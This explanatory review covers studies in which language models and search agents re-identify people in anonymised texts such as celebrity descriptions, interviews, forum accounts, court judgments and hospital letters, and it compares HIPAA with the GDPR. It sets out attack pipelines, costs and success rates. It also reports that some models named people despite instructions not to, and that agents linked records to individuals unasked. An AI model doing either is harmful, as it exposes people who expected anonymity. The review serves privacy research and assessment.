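In 2023, Patsakis and Lykousas removed Textwash's labels from the 1,080 texts in the second study and gave the texts to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, without letting it search the web. It named the right person in 784 texts, or 73%, whereas human readers had identified 285. When asked for a second guess, it got another 77 right.

The two results are scored differently, because the human figure averages about two readers per text, but the gap between them is too large for the scoring to explain. Kleinberg and colleagues scored a correct name at about 1 and a wrong one at 0 or more. The human average was 0.42, so the share of correct human answers can't have been much above 42%.

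GPT-3.5 did better than people for all 20 celebrities, and almost eight times as well for Daniel Radcliffe. Its most common mistakes were to confuse Judi Dench with Meryl Streep and Radcliffe with Daniel Craig. In both cases, it found the right kind of person but didn't rule out the wrong candidate. Some of its apparent mistakes were correct. It repeatedly seemed to confuse J. K. Rowling with Sam Smith, but when Patsakis and Lykousas read the texts, they found that eight had been labelled with the wrong one of these two names.

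They then tried two ways of using the model to protect the texts. In the first, GPT-3.5 rewrote the original descriptions to remove anything that could identify the person. The results read more smoothly than Textwash's output, but with two guesses the model could still name the person in 738 of them (68%), compared with 80% for Textwash. A rewritten description of Adele still mentions a well-known singer and songwriter who won several awards, went to school with other notable people and does charity work.

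In the second, they took the 784 texts whose subjects GPT-3.5 had identified on its first guess, had it flag the identifying passages in the originals, and deleted them. The model could still identify 459 people, or 59%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 68%, because it excludes the texts whose subjects the model hadn't identified at the start. The flagged passages often included words that Textwash had left in, such as "singer", "actor" and "author". But they used the same model to select the deletions and test the result, so a model with different knowledge might have recognised more people.

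The experiment was easier than most real attempts at re-identification because Patsakis and Lykousas told the model to expect a celebrity. If about 10,000 people count as celebrities, that hint supplies about 20 of the 33 bits needed to single someone out. The hint was probably unnecessary for many of the texts, since they mentioned awards, film roles or international fame. The human readers would also have noticed after a few texts that everyone was famous.

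The instructions also asked only for the most likely name, so the model had no way to indicate uncertainty. A user with a real document would get a name every time, and on these texts more than a quarter of the names would have been wrong.

### Newer models and less famous people

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, on anonymised encyclopedia biographies. The biographies came from DB-Bio, a collection that *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* introduced in 2024. Given three guesses at each biography, Gemini named about 42% of the people after ordinary detection software had masked their personal details. It named 22% after one anonymiser built on GPT-5 had rewritten the biographies, and 26% after another had.

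These rates are below GPT-3.5's 73%, but Gemini isn't necessarily worse at the task. Most people in DB-Bio, though notable, are presumably less famous than Elton John. The anonymisers also had to leave enough information for software to identify each person's occupation, so the model nearly always had that clue.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested what newer models have memorized about people who are not celebrities. They selected 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages with more information. A language model used those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person about using AI at work. They then removed the names and asked other models to identify each person.

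Without web access, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified between 15% and 28% of the people. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from 2025, identified 2.8%. Anyone can download the three newer models and run them privately without a company's approval. The people in the test had all published information about themselves, and the models may have learned about them from those pages or from the Reddit posts. The results therefore don't apply to someone with no public presence.

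Wen and Li also let the models search the web, which helped to distinguish names the models remembered from names they found. In nearly half of the cases that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash solved, the model searched for the person's name before it had appeared in any search result, so it was checking a guess it had already made. When Wen and Li repeated these cases without web access, the two models still solved about 80% of them, but they solved only 25% and 18% of the cases where the name had first appeared in the search results.

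A model without web access can also misjudge how reliable its guesses are. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search, and the guesses it gave its highest confidence rating were right only 55% of the time, compared with 99% with search. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash became more cautious, and more than 93% of the guesses they rated highly likely were correct. A good guess from memory may therefore still need checking against a document.

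### Matching biographies to profiles

A model can also match a redacted text against a list of people instead of generating a name. Morris, Chiu and colleagues did this with Wikipedia in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (2022). They paired the opening of each biography with its profile, the box of facts beside the article. They trained a model on about 583,000 pairs, then used it to match redacted biographies from outside the training data against a list of 728,321 profiles.

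One neural network turns the biography into a list of numbers, $f$, and another does the same for each profile, giving $g_1, g_2$ and so on. Multiplying the numbers in $f$ by the corresponding numbers in $g_i$ and adding the results gives a score, $f \cdot g_i$, for how well profile $i$ fits. The model converts these scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{profile } i \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{f \cdot g_i}}{\sum_j e^{f \cdot g_j}}$$

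During training, Morris and colleagues hid a random number of words in each biography, so the model learned to use whatever remained.

They counted a biography as re-identified if at least one of several versions of the model ranked the right profile first. They re-identified 80% of the biographies with all named entities removed, and 32% with every word that also appeared in the profile removed. An ordinary search program that matches words re-identified 4% and 0%, respectively. The trained model did better because it could connect different words. In a biography of the sculptor Tim Tolkien, for example, it could infer from the place name "Cradley Heath, West Midlands" that he was English.

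To find out which words gave people away, Morris and colleagues ran the process in reverse. A program removed whichever word most reduced the probability of the right profile, then repeated this until that profile was no longer among the best matches. As well as names and dates, it removed some very ordinary words:

- In a biography of an American musician, it removed "American" and also the "an" before it. "An" fits "American" or "English" but rules out "Canadian" and "French".
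- In a biography of the fencer Madoko Hisagae, it removed "She" and "women's". The best match then became a male fencer.

The number of hidden words can also be a clue. Morris and colleagues discuss an ice hockey player whose team's name appears as three masks in a row. Only 11 of the 32 teams in the National Hockey League have three-word names, so the number of masks alone gives about 1.5 bits of information about the team.

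These findings seem to conflict with those of Patsakis and Lykousas. GPT-3.5 included only 59 pronouns in the passages it flagged as identifying, whereas Textwash had removed 2,365 from the same texts. The likely explanation is that a pronoun adds almost nothing to "singer with ginger hair who wrote 'Shape of You'" but can show which fencer is meant when only two candidates remain.

Morris and colleagues showed that a word's rarity is a poor guide to how much it reveals, which the Textwash results also suggest. When they removed the rarest words first, they had to hide 71% of each text to bring the re-identification rate below 5%. With their own method, they had to hide only 36%.

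Their task differs from that of a human reader because the right answer was always on a list of 728,321 profiles. Choosing one profile from that list takes about 19.5 bits of information, compared with 33 to single out one person in the whole world. In an early trial, people found it nearly impossible to identify who the texts described, even when few words were hidden. The results are more relevant to an organisation that already holds files on everyone a text could be about, such as an insurer with a customer database.

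Wikipedia may also have made the task easier. Biographies of similar people often follow the same sentence pattern, so a model could learn something from the positions of the removed words. The networks had also been trained on Wikipedia before Morris and colleagues trained them to match profiles. The researchers doubt that the networks were recalling those articles, partly because the networks made no correct matches before the second round of training. That is weak evidence, because the networks hadn't yet learned to compare a text with a profile.

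### Filling the gaps from background documents

Software can try to restore what the redactor removed before it tries to name the person. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, give it a collection of background documents. It selects the 100 documents most similar to the redacted text, then searches them for the passages most relevant to a given gap. A language model uses these passages and the words around the gap to guess what is missing. The software inserts the guess into the text, where it can help with the next gap.

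Charpentier and Lison varied what the software could look up. They tested it on Wikipedia biographies, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and artificial patient notes. The table shows how often a small model they trained for the task restored a passage exactly.

| Documents available | Biographies | Judgments | Patient notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| General background | 8% | 11% | 19% |
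| Also the originals of the other texts | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| Also the original of the same text | 80% | 66% | 91% |

The last row is close to a test of copying, since the software had the unredacted text. The result is still relevant where the original is online, as it is for these judgments, but anyone who has found the original can read the names there without a language model.

The rows above it show how much the results depend on having other documents about the same person. Results for the patient notes improved most when the software could read the other notes, probably because many of the 85 patients had several notes. General background helped much less, even for the judgments, where Charpentier and Lison provided unusually generous background, including a news article, a blog post and a court report that they had a language model write about each test case.

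Filling the gaps did not always reveal who the person was. In a final step, another model ranked the names of the 127 applicants in the test judgments. With the gaps unfilled, it put the right name in its top ten for 28% of the judgments, compared with 8% for a random ranking. This rose to only 32% after the software filled the gaps using general background, but to 61% when the original judgment was available. Many of the restored passages are dates and places, which may be correct without pointing clearly to one applicant.

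In a follow-up, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) tested whether the order of the guesses matters, since each guess can make later ones better or worse. They tried filling the gaps from top to bottom, from bottom to top, in random order, and from easiest to hardest for the model. No order was clearly best, but combining the answers from all of them helped. With general background, any single order restored between 10.5% and 12.1% of passages exactly, while the combination restored 14.5%.

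They then replaced the model with a version trained to reason at length before answering, which took about 25 times as long. The combined result rose only from 14.5% to 15.3% with general background, but from 48.7% to 57.2% with the original judgments available. Both models were small and each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The pattern still makes sense, because a model can't work out a date or a town if the answer isn't in any text it was trained on or given.

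### Memorised text or known facts

A model might identify a famous person because it has memorised a passage like the redacted one, or because it infers the name from facts about the person in its training data. If it relied on memorised wording, paraphrasing a text would protect the person in it.

In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether language models could identify people from 10,000 Wikipedia biographies with the names removed. Five models were tested on both the original pages and paraphrases, with each text limited to 1,000 characters. Given five guesses, they got at least part of the name right for an average of 35% of the originals and 33% of the paraphrases. When both versions were limited to eight sentences instead, the rates were 33% and 28%. The paraphrased sentences were about a third shorter, so some of that drop may reflect missing information.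 The small effect of paraphrasing suggests that exact wording matters little. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, reached 71%. The scoring was generous, since "Max Orwell" would count as a match for George Orwell.

The celebrity descriptions also suggest that GPT-3.5 used facts about people rather than memorised text. Volunteers had written the descriptions for the study, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. Patsakis and Lykousas also had it fill the 23 gaps in one description, and it got 20 right. In two of the three mistakes, it named Burberry and Lancôme as companies the celebrity had advertised, where the volunteer had written Vogue and Chanel. Patsakis and Lykousas found that she had worked for Burberry and Lancôme too. A model reproducing memorised text would have given the volunteer's answers. The test would be less convincing with a newer model, because Kleinberg and colleagues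 put the original descriptions online in 2022.

A model can also match people using only facts it receives during the test. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a famous experiment with film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names. They gave GPT-5 the records of 1,000 customers and a few ratings from one of them, with some of the scores changed by a star and the dates shifted by up to three weeks. The model could run code but had no web access. With two ratings, it found the right customer 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the method researchers had designed for this data and 53% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, both models were right at least 97% of the time.

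The Netflix experiment shows that a model can weigh weak clues and discard poor matches without having memorised anything about the people. It is weak evidence of how well a model would search for an unknown person, because the records are tables and the right customer was always among the 1,000.

Success on famous people therefore probably reflects both memory and reasoning. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (2024) also points out that models remember facts about celebrities because so many people have written about them. The model then reasons from those facts to a name. Patsakis and Lykousas used celebrities partly as a stand-in for the clients of a company that trains a model on its own files. This comparison is reasonable for reasoning but less so for memory, because a model has been trained on thousands of documents about Adele, while a client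 may appear in only one or two.

Swiss court rulings show how large this difference can be. Nyffenegger and colleagues tested several models on 7,673 anonymised rulings, including small ones trained on Swiss news or court decisions. The models correctly identified only one person. The researchers tried GPT-4 on 50 of the rulings, and it kept answering that the person's name wasn't in the text, so it may have been able to identify people but refused to.

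They also collected seven rulings that they had themselves linked to a person using newspaper articles. No model could name any of the seven people from memory, even though the relevant news was in the training data. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of each ruling, along with passages that a search program had picked from about 1,700 articles. It correctly identified five of the seven people but gave the full name of only one.

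## Whether people who are not famous can be identified

Most people are more like the parties in those Swiss rulings than like Adele. Language models' training data contains little or nothing about them, so anyone who wants their names has to search. A search can succeed only if there is a searchable record of the person, such as a staff page or a news report, and the text contains a clue that matches it.

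Suppose the coastguard lists its lighthouse keepers online. A stranger who reads in a letter that a patient "keeps the lighthouse" and has burns from a ferry fire can look up the fire, work out which island is meant and find Ingrid Solheim's name on the list. If no website names the keepers, the stranger can identify the island but not her. A page about her chess victories wouldn't help, because the letter doesn't mention chess.

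Wen and Li used their 822 imaginary interviews to measure where searches fail, testing models that could search the web. Once the right name had appeared in a model's search results, the model identified the person in 91% of cases. But even the model that searched best turned up the name for only 53% of the interviews. Current models fail mainly because their searches miss the right page, which they usually recognise when they find it.

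### Scientists who described their research

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, conducted by a chatbot, about how people use AI at work. Of these, 125 were with scientists. Anthropic redacted some details before publication, but *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that some of the scientists could still be identified.

One language model picked out the 24 interviews in which a scientist discussed published work. Another searched the web for publications that fitted each project, noted what did and didn't match, and rated its confidence. It gave seven interviews the highest rating, and Li confirmed six of them by comparing each interview with the publication in detail. The paper discussed in the seventh was probably still under review, so the model couldn't have found it, but it did find earlier papers by much the same group. Each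 attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

A research project is a very strong quasi-identifier. Few people will have worked on any given project, because researchers are supposed to publish something new. Catalogues list papers and theses by author, and the technical vocabulary includes rare words that can be searched for. The chatbot also began by asking each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. Some scientists held details back at first, but the chatbot's follow-up questions drew out enough to make the project recognisable.

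Finding the paper doesn't always identify the speaker. If it has six authors, the anonymity set is six, though a remark about "my supervisor" might rule out one or two of them. A thesis has only one author, and some of Li's six matches were theses or dissertations.

Some scientists had criticised their collaborators, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that a university or journal might not allow. Li asked Anthropic to take the collection down, at least temporarily. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released and that it had advised them not to share identifying information. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the interviews with the general workforce, the chatbot had told people that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

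In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and colleagues gave 33 of the scientists' interviews to a search agent, a language model that decides what to look up and when to stop. They judged that it named nine people correctly and two wrongly. It gave no name for the other 22.

Both tests used only interviews that discussed past research. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, searched for the people behind all 1,250 and found verifiable evidence in 53 cases, or about 4%. They counted an interview if the evidence pointed to one person or to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Wen and Li checked the same collection more strictly, running the search up to four times for each promising interview and keeping a match only if the same person came up at least three times. That left 43 interviews, or 3.4%, and the rate was higher among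 scientists than in the other groups.

No participant has confirmed a match, so the 53 and the 43 are convincing but unproven matches. These counts also leave out people whom a colleague would recognise but a search can't find.

### The same interviews after redaction

Li and colleagues then ran the redaction tool Presidio on the 53 interviews and gave the redacted versions to three search agents. GPT-5.1 still identified 26 of the 53, Gemini 3 Flash identified 27, and GPT-5.4 mini identified 40.

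These rates, from 49% to 75%, don't apply to interviews in general, because the researchers selected the 53 interviews after a search had already identified someone in each. The 26 to 40 interviews make up between 2% and 3% of the whole collection.

Some of the failures may have had nothing to do with Presidio, because agents choose different searches each time and can miss someone they found before, even in an unchanged text. Without a repeat run on the unredacted interviews, it's hard to tell how much protection Presidio added, but it probably wasn't much, since Presidio has no category for research projects. An anonymiser that Li and colleagues designed to rewrite such details reduced the count to seven or fewer.

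Wen and Li ran a similar test on 143 of their imaginary interviews. At least one model had already identified the person in each of them. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters and lowered the average success rate from 75% to 62%. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews.

### Professors and actors

Across all 822 imaginary interviews, the five best combinations of model and settings identified 47% to 48% of the people. That is more than ten times the rate for the real interviews, largely because everyone in the imaginary interviews had web pages about themselves, and the model that wrote the interviews was told to include as many details from those pages as it naturally could. Wen and Li warn against reading their figures as an estimate for the general population.

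Because the researchers knew every true name, they could compare occupations. When only high-confidence answers are counted, models identified professors most often, at an average of 51%, and actors least often, at 6%. Wen and Li suggest this is because public indexes list a professor's university, field and publications, which together fit one person, whereas a film credit fits a whole cast.

The interviews may have exaggerated this difference. On average, they included 25% of the facts collected about each actor, compared with 44% for journalists. The interviews were about using AI at work, a topic that gives an actor little reason to mention old films.

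More than half of the 822 were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors, who often need a public profile. A test of people who usually don't need one, such as nurses and lorry drivers, would probably produce a much lower rate.

Wen and Li also tested whether telling models not to identify anyone would stop them from doing so. On the 143 interviews, average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%, but compliance varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, named nobody, while Llama 4 Maverick named someone in 139 interviews. In 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, the correct name had already appeared in its search results. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can also leave the instruction out.

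### Matching accounts across websites

People who post under a pseudonym for several years often reveal far more than they would in a single interview. They might mention a former employer, a degree, two cities and a dislike of one programming language. Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could use such remarks to match accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to LinkedIn profiles, where people list their careers under their real names.

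They needed cases where they already knew the answer. They found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. Their method had four steps:

- A language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner.
- Software compared the summaries and picked the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile.
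- One language model chose the best of the 100, or none, and a more capable one checked the choice.
- The second model gave a confidence score, and the researchers discarded matches below a chosen threshold.

A higher threshold means fewer wrong matches but also fewer matches overall. Recall is the share of people matched correctly, and precision is the share of matches that were correct. With the threshold set for 90% precision, recall was 68% when the method chose among 1,000 accounts and 55% when it chose among 89,000. At 99% precision, recall was still 45%. A method adapted from one that researchers had used on the Netflix ratings had a recall of 0.1%.

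People who write more are much easier to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in several forums and, using only opinions about films, tried to match each user's comments in the largest forum with the same user's comments elsewhere. At 90% precision, recall was 8.5% overall, but it rose from 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

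They also gave a search agent summaries of 338 Hacker News accounts and had it look for the owners on the open web. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly. This cost one to four dollars per account.

These people had all linked to their real names on their own profiles, so they weren't trying to hide. Deleting the link afterwards doesn't remove the employer or home town they felt free to mention, which someone with a reason to stay anonymous might never have written. The Reddit test avoids this problem by splitting one account in two, but the two halves are probably more alike than a person's main account and a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both biases and say their recall figures may be too high for real pseudonymous users.

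People are also harder to identify from redacted documents than from online accounts. A hospital letter may contain three or four usable clues, whereas a busy forum account contains hundreds, so the 68% can't be used as an estimate for letters.

### Court judgments

Courts publish judgments about people who often have no public profile. Evert describes an experiment by Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in which 54 law students tried to recover hidden information from 50 published German decisions. They had up to 35 minutes for each.

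The students recovered some information of every type, whichever technique the court had used to hide it. Initials were especially weak. Courts used them about as often as complete omissions, but they accounted for nearly four times as many confirmed successes. More than half of the successes relied on inferences from details the courts had left in place.

A success in this experiment could mean identifying a company, a public authority or a town rather than a person. The decisions also came mainly from higher courts, whose cases are more likely to appear in the news.

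Evert's own team later tested ten verdicts from German district courts, which hear everyday disputes such as those between landlords and tenants. The researchers picked verdicts with many risky quasi-identifiers. Six people, again with 35 minutes per verdict, tried to identify the people involved but identified no one. They recognised only an insurance company, from the format of its case reference, and a city, from the figures in its official index of rents.

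Ten verdicts are too few to show that the risk is low. If a determined reader could identify someone in one out of four verdicts, a sample of ten would contain no such verdict about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$). Still, the result is reassuring for this type of case, because the team chose texts that looked risky.

The team also tested 17 published verdicts in more prominent cases, which earlier work had shown to be vulnerable. Annotators first anonymised them thoroughly, replacing the true names, dates and places with realistic false ones, known as surrogates. The attacks then succeeded on only a few verdicts, mostly because the press had covered the case.

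Press coverage was also decisive in the seven Swiss rulings that Nyffenegger and colleagues linked to newspaper articles through details such as the case number or the length of a prison sentence. Each article mentioned different facts about the person, so no single one was enough. The researchers therefore gathered about 100 articles per ruling, partly by searching for the person's name.

A real attacker doesn't have the name to search for, so GPT-4's five successes out of seven show what a model can do after someone else has done the hardest part, which is finding the articles. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases. That was reasonable given their results, but it is a poor guide to the risk in 2026, because the models they tested in 2023 couldn't search the web and current agents can look for the articles themselves.

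Even without a language model, readers can identify someone whose case was in the news. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that Switzerland registered at least 18 name-change requests over about a decade from convicted people who had been re-identified, and they blame careless media coverage.

### Hospital letters

Some of the lowest figures come from a test of German discharge letters. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) combined 13 detection programs and replaced every name that any of them found. In 400 letters from a cardiology department, the combination missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. It also flagged about 13% of the words that weren't identifiers.

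They then tried to recover the names in several ways:

- They compared how often each surrogate occurred with how common real names are. This revealed nobody.
- They compared the words around a surrogate with the words around known people in other letters. A version trained for the task put the right person first in about one of 138 attempts, which is no better than guessing.
- They showed a language model a passage and ten possible names. It chose correctly 8.5% of the time with surrogates and 12% with placeholders, when guessing would give 10%.

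In a newsletter post also called *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe". He advises hospitals to spend money on finding more identifiers rather than on replacing them more cleverly.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the letters came from an already de-identified collection, and the researchers inserted artificial names to have something to detect. An outsider without access to the original records had no real patient to find. Even on the unaltered letters, comparing the surrounding words succeeded in under 3% of attempts, partly because discharge letters use similar phrases for every patient. Maier and colleagues say the near-zero figures reflect the collection more than the protection.

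None of these attacks used a search engine or anything a neighbour would know. Ingrid Solheim's letter would therefore pass the test if the programs replaced her name but left in the mention of the lighthouse.

The results for other texts were less reassuring. Given judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with placeholders, the language model picked the right name from a list of ten 34% of the time, probably because it had memorized the cases. In a large collection of company emails, the trained comparison ranked the right person first in only 4% of attempts, but that is 146 times the rate expected from guessing among 3,697 people.

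Hiding names doesn't prevent attribute disclosure either. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Xin and colleagues in which commercial software removed the identifiers from medical records and chatbot conversations. Someone with additional information about a person could still infer sensitive details from the remaining text.

### Why the results differ

The rates in these studies range from almost nothing to three quarters, largely because the researchers chose their texts in such different ways.

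| Study | How the researchers chose the texts | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all interviews | the whole Anthropic collection | 53 of 1,250 (4%) |
| Li and colleagues, after Presidio | interviews already solved once | 26 to 40 of 53 (49% to 75%) |
| Wen and Li | people with web pages about themselves | up to 48% of 822 |
| Lermen and colleagues, web search | users who had linked to their real names | 226 of 338 (67%) |
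| Evert, district courts | everyday disputes with many risky clues | none in 10 verdicts |
| Nyffenegger and colleagues | one court's rulings from 2019 | 1 in 7,673 rulings |

The high rates all come from people the researchers knew had a findable trace. The 4% is the most useful figure for someone about to publish a similar set of interviews, because it covers a whole collection. It would be a poor estimate for a collection of only scientists or only bus drivers.

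Many tenants and drivers in district-court cases have never appeared online in connection with the dispute. Even a specific description, such as a flooded cellar and a quarrel over a parrot, does not identify them if nobody else has written about it. A newspaper report can make them identifiable, because it repeats the facts of the case and may add a name, an age or a street.

People are also easier to identify when their role is rare. A thesis topic may fit only one person in the world, while thousands of motorists have a minor collision each year. Someone who wasn't at the accident may therefore be unable to tell which of many motorists a district-court verdict describes, even if it contains many details.

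Thorough redaction seems to help. The 17 prominent German verdicts were vulnerable to re-identification as the courts published them, but only a few still were after annotators replaced the names and changed the surrounding details. Anthropic's redaction was much lighter and left descriptions of whole research projects in the text.

The human tests had a strict time limit, so they understate the risk from a persistent reader, such as a journalist who might spend a week on a verdict. Agents add to the risk by making it cheap to search for everyone. At Li's prices, searching for all 1,250 Anthropic interviewees would cost at most $625, whereas a person spending 35 minutes on each would need about 730 hours. Someone who doesn't care whom they find could succeed only 4% of the time and still identify 50 people.

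The age of a test also matters. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, used web search to identify 42% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the older model was small, but the Swiss experiment used even older models without search, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on its low rate.

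### Wrong names

A search that ends with the wrong name can do harm. Evert's six attackers identified none of the real people, but they produced many false leads. They found existing surnames and addresses, confused one insurer with another, and found press reports of a similar accident whose date was exactly one month off. Realistic surrogates may encourage such mistakes, because an invented name or address can belong to a real person.

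Language models also produce many wrong names. Wen and Li let the models suggest several candidates for each interview. For the six strongest combinations with web search, only 18% to 45% of the names were correct. Among the names that the models rated as likely or very likely, 89% to 97% were correct, so a careful user could discard most of the errors. But this filter worked badly for actors, for whom 52% of the confident suggestions across all the models were wrong.

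The model sometimes failed to identify a person even when the true name had appeared in its search results. In 82% of these failures, it named someone else.

Errors become more common when many of the people someone searches for can't be found. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let $\pi$ be the share of people who really are among the candidates. Of those people, the method names a share $t$ correctly and a share $w$ wrongly. It also names someone for a share $f$ of the people who aren't among the candidates at all. The precision is then

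$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + \pi w + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a method gives the right name for half of the people who can be found, the wrong name for another 5%, and also a name for 5% of the people who can't be found. If everyone can be found, 91% of the names it gives are right. Now suppose someone applies the same method to 1,000 redacted letters, and only ten of the patients have any trace online. It will name about five of those ten correctly, but it will also give about 50 wrong names, nearly all for patients who can't be found, so only 9% of the names will be right.

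An attacker can reduce these errors by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, one of their methods would still find 9% of those users at 90% precision. This would require the method to wrongly name someone for only about one in a million unmatched users, an error rate too low to measure with the 5,000 unmatched users they tested.

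Repeating a search helps remove unstable answers. Wen and Li repeated the search for 72 real interviews in which it had confidently named a person, and only 42 passed. (The 43rd match came from a different search method.) Some of the 30 rejected names may have been right. But a name that keeps coming up can also be wrong, since a search engine favours people who have web pages. If two engineers fit a description and only one has a profile online, an agent may pick that one every time.

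People with a public profile can therefore suffer from someone else's anonymity. If details in an anonymous interview point to a paper with six authors, at most one of them gave the interview, but colleagues may suspect any of the six of having criticised the others. Those who weren't interviewed can't prove it unless the real speaker comes forward. A correct surname can also lead readers to suspect the wrong person. Nyffenegger and colleagues point out that some Swiss names, such as Schmid, are so common that a name alone may not show who is meant.

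Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during ordinary tasks, even when nobody had asked them to identify anyone. A manager who asks an agent to summarise anonymous complaints could see an employee's name in the answer and not know how the agent arrived at it.

Wen and Li withheld the names they had matched to the real Anthropic interviews. Publishing them could have exposed participants who expected anonymity, or attributed their words to people who never took part.

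## When the law treats a description as identifying

Suppose the clinic that treated Ingrid Solheim wants to give her letter to researchers who study burns. It has removed her name, the town and the date, but the letter still mentions the lighthouse and the ferry fire. Whether privacy law protects the letter depends partly on where the clinic is. In the US, the clinic can use HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers to decide what to remove. In Europe, the GDPR protects the letter as long as someone could work out who she is by means they are reasonably likely to use.

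Once a hospital has de-identified a record under HIPAA, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what anyone does with it. Anonymised text also falls outside the GDPR. A European clinic can still share a letter that does not count as anonymised, but it needs a legal basis, normally has to inform the patient, and must keep the letter secure.

### What HIPAA requires beyond the list

HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. In the simpler one, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Seventeen are specific, including names, phone numbers, most places smaller than a state and every part of a date except the year. The other is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

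None of the 17 specific entries covers jobs, but the catch-all entry can cover them. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as current president of the state university.

Even after removing everything on the list, the hospital fails the standard if it has "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient, alone or combined with other information. HHS's example is a patient described as a *former* president of the state university. A university has one current president but may have several living former ones, which is presumably why HHS discusses the two under different rules. Almost any further detail, such as age or state of residence, would show which former president the patient is.

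HHS describes three other hospitals that would fail:

- One knows that the researcher receiving the data has a relative in it and could recognise the relative's operations.
- One knows that the press reported a patient's unusually large multiple birth.
- One has learned that the recipient has a way to identify patients.

Actual knowledge means "clear and direct knowledge", and HHS says that reading studies of re-identification doesn't provide it. A hospital can therefore keep using Safe Harbor even after learning how cheaply a language model found scientists from descriptions of their research. The rule also gives hospitals a reason not to test their own letters, because searching online and finding a patient would give them actual knowledge they might otherwise lack. HHS limits this incentive by treating some clues as too obvious to overlook. In the case of the former president, it says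 the hospital "must have concluded" that the patient was identifiable.

The same rules apply to free text as to tables, but HHS requires hospitals to remove a listed identifier only if it is recognisable as one. They must remove a statement that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, but can keep a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" because it could be the patient's home, a previous doctor's address or the scene of a car accident. HHS acknowledges that doctors' accounts of a patient's history and lifestyle may make the patient easy to identify.

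The other way to comply is to have a statistical expert assess the record. The expert must find and document that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying the patient with other reasonably available information is very small. This suits text better than the list, because an expert can consider the lighthouse and the fire together. But someone has to pay the expert, and for most letters nobody can calculate how many people fit the description.

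HIPAA is also limited to health-care providers, insurers, the clearing houses that process their records, and the contractors that work for them. A sociologist's interviews or a newspaper's court report can be full of medical details and still not be covered.

### The European test

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It has no checklist for deciding whether someone can be identified. Under Recital 26, part of the law's preamble, the holder of the information must consider all the means that it, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. Boyes Turner's *Data anonymisation*, a law firm's guide to the UK version of the law, lists the main factors as cost, time and the available technology.

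These factors exclude far-fetched ways of identifying someone. In theory, a person could interview every resident of a country to find the lighthouse keeper with burns, but nobody would. Searching online for "ferry fire", however, takes seconds. As search tools improve, a description that was not identifying can become identifying, even if the text stays the same.

### One letter under both laws

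The table shows how both laws apply to the version of Ingrid Solheim's letter in which her brother drives her home. The comparison requires assuming that a US hospital could have written the same letter.

| Detail | Under HIPAA | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid Solheim | remove as a name | identifies her directly |
| Skarvik | remove as a place smaller than a state | narrows the search to one town |
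| 3 March | remove, but the year could stay | narrows it to one day's patients |
| "Lamps" | remove, if the clerk recognises it as a name | identifies her to the islanders |
| keeps the lighthouse | remove if unique to her, or if the hospital knows it could identify her | a staff list or a neighbour can supply the name |
| burns from the ferry fire | remove if the hospital knows it could identify her | news reports show which island |
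| brother is the harbour master | remove if unique to him, or if the hospital knows it could identify her | his name leads to his sister |

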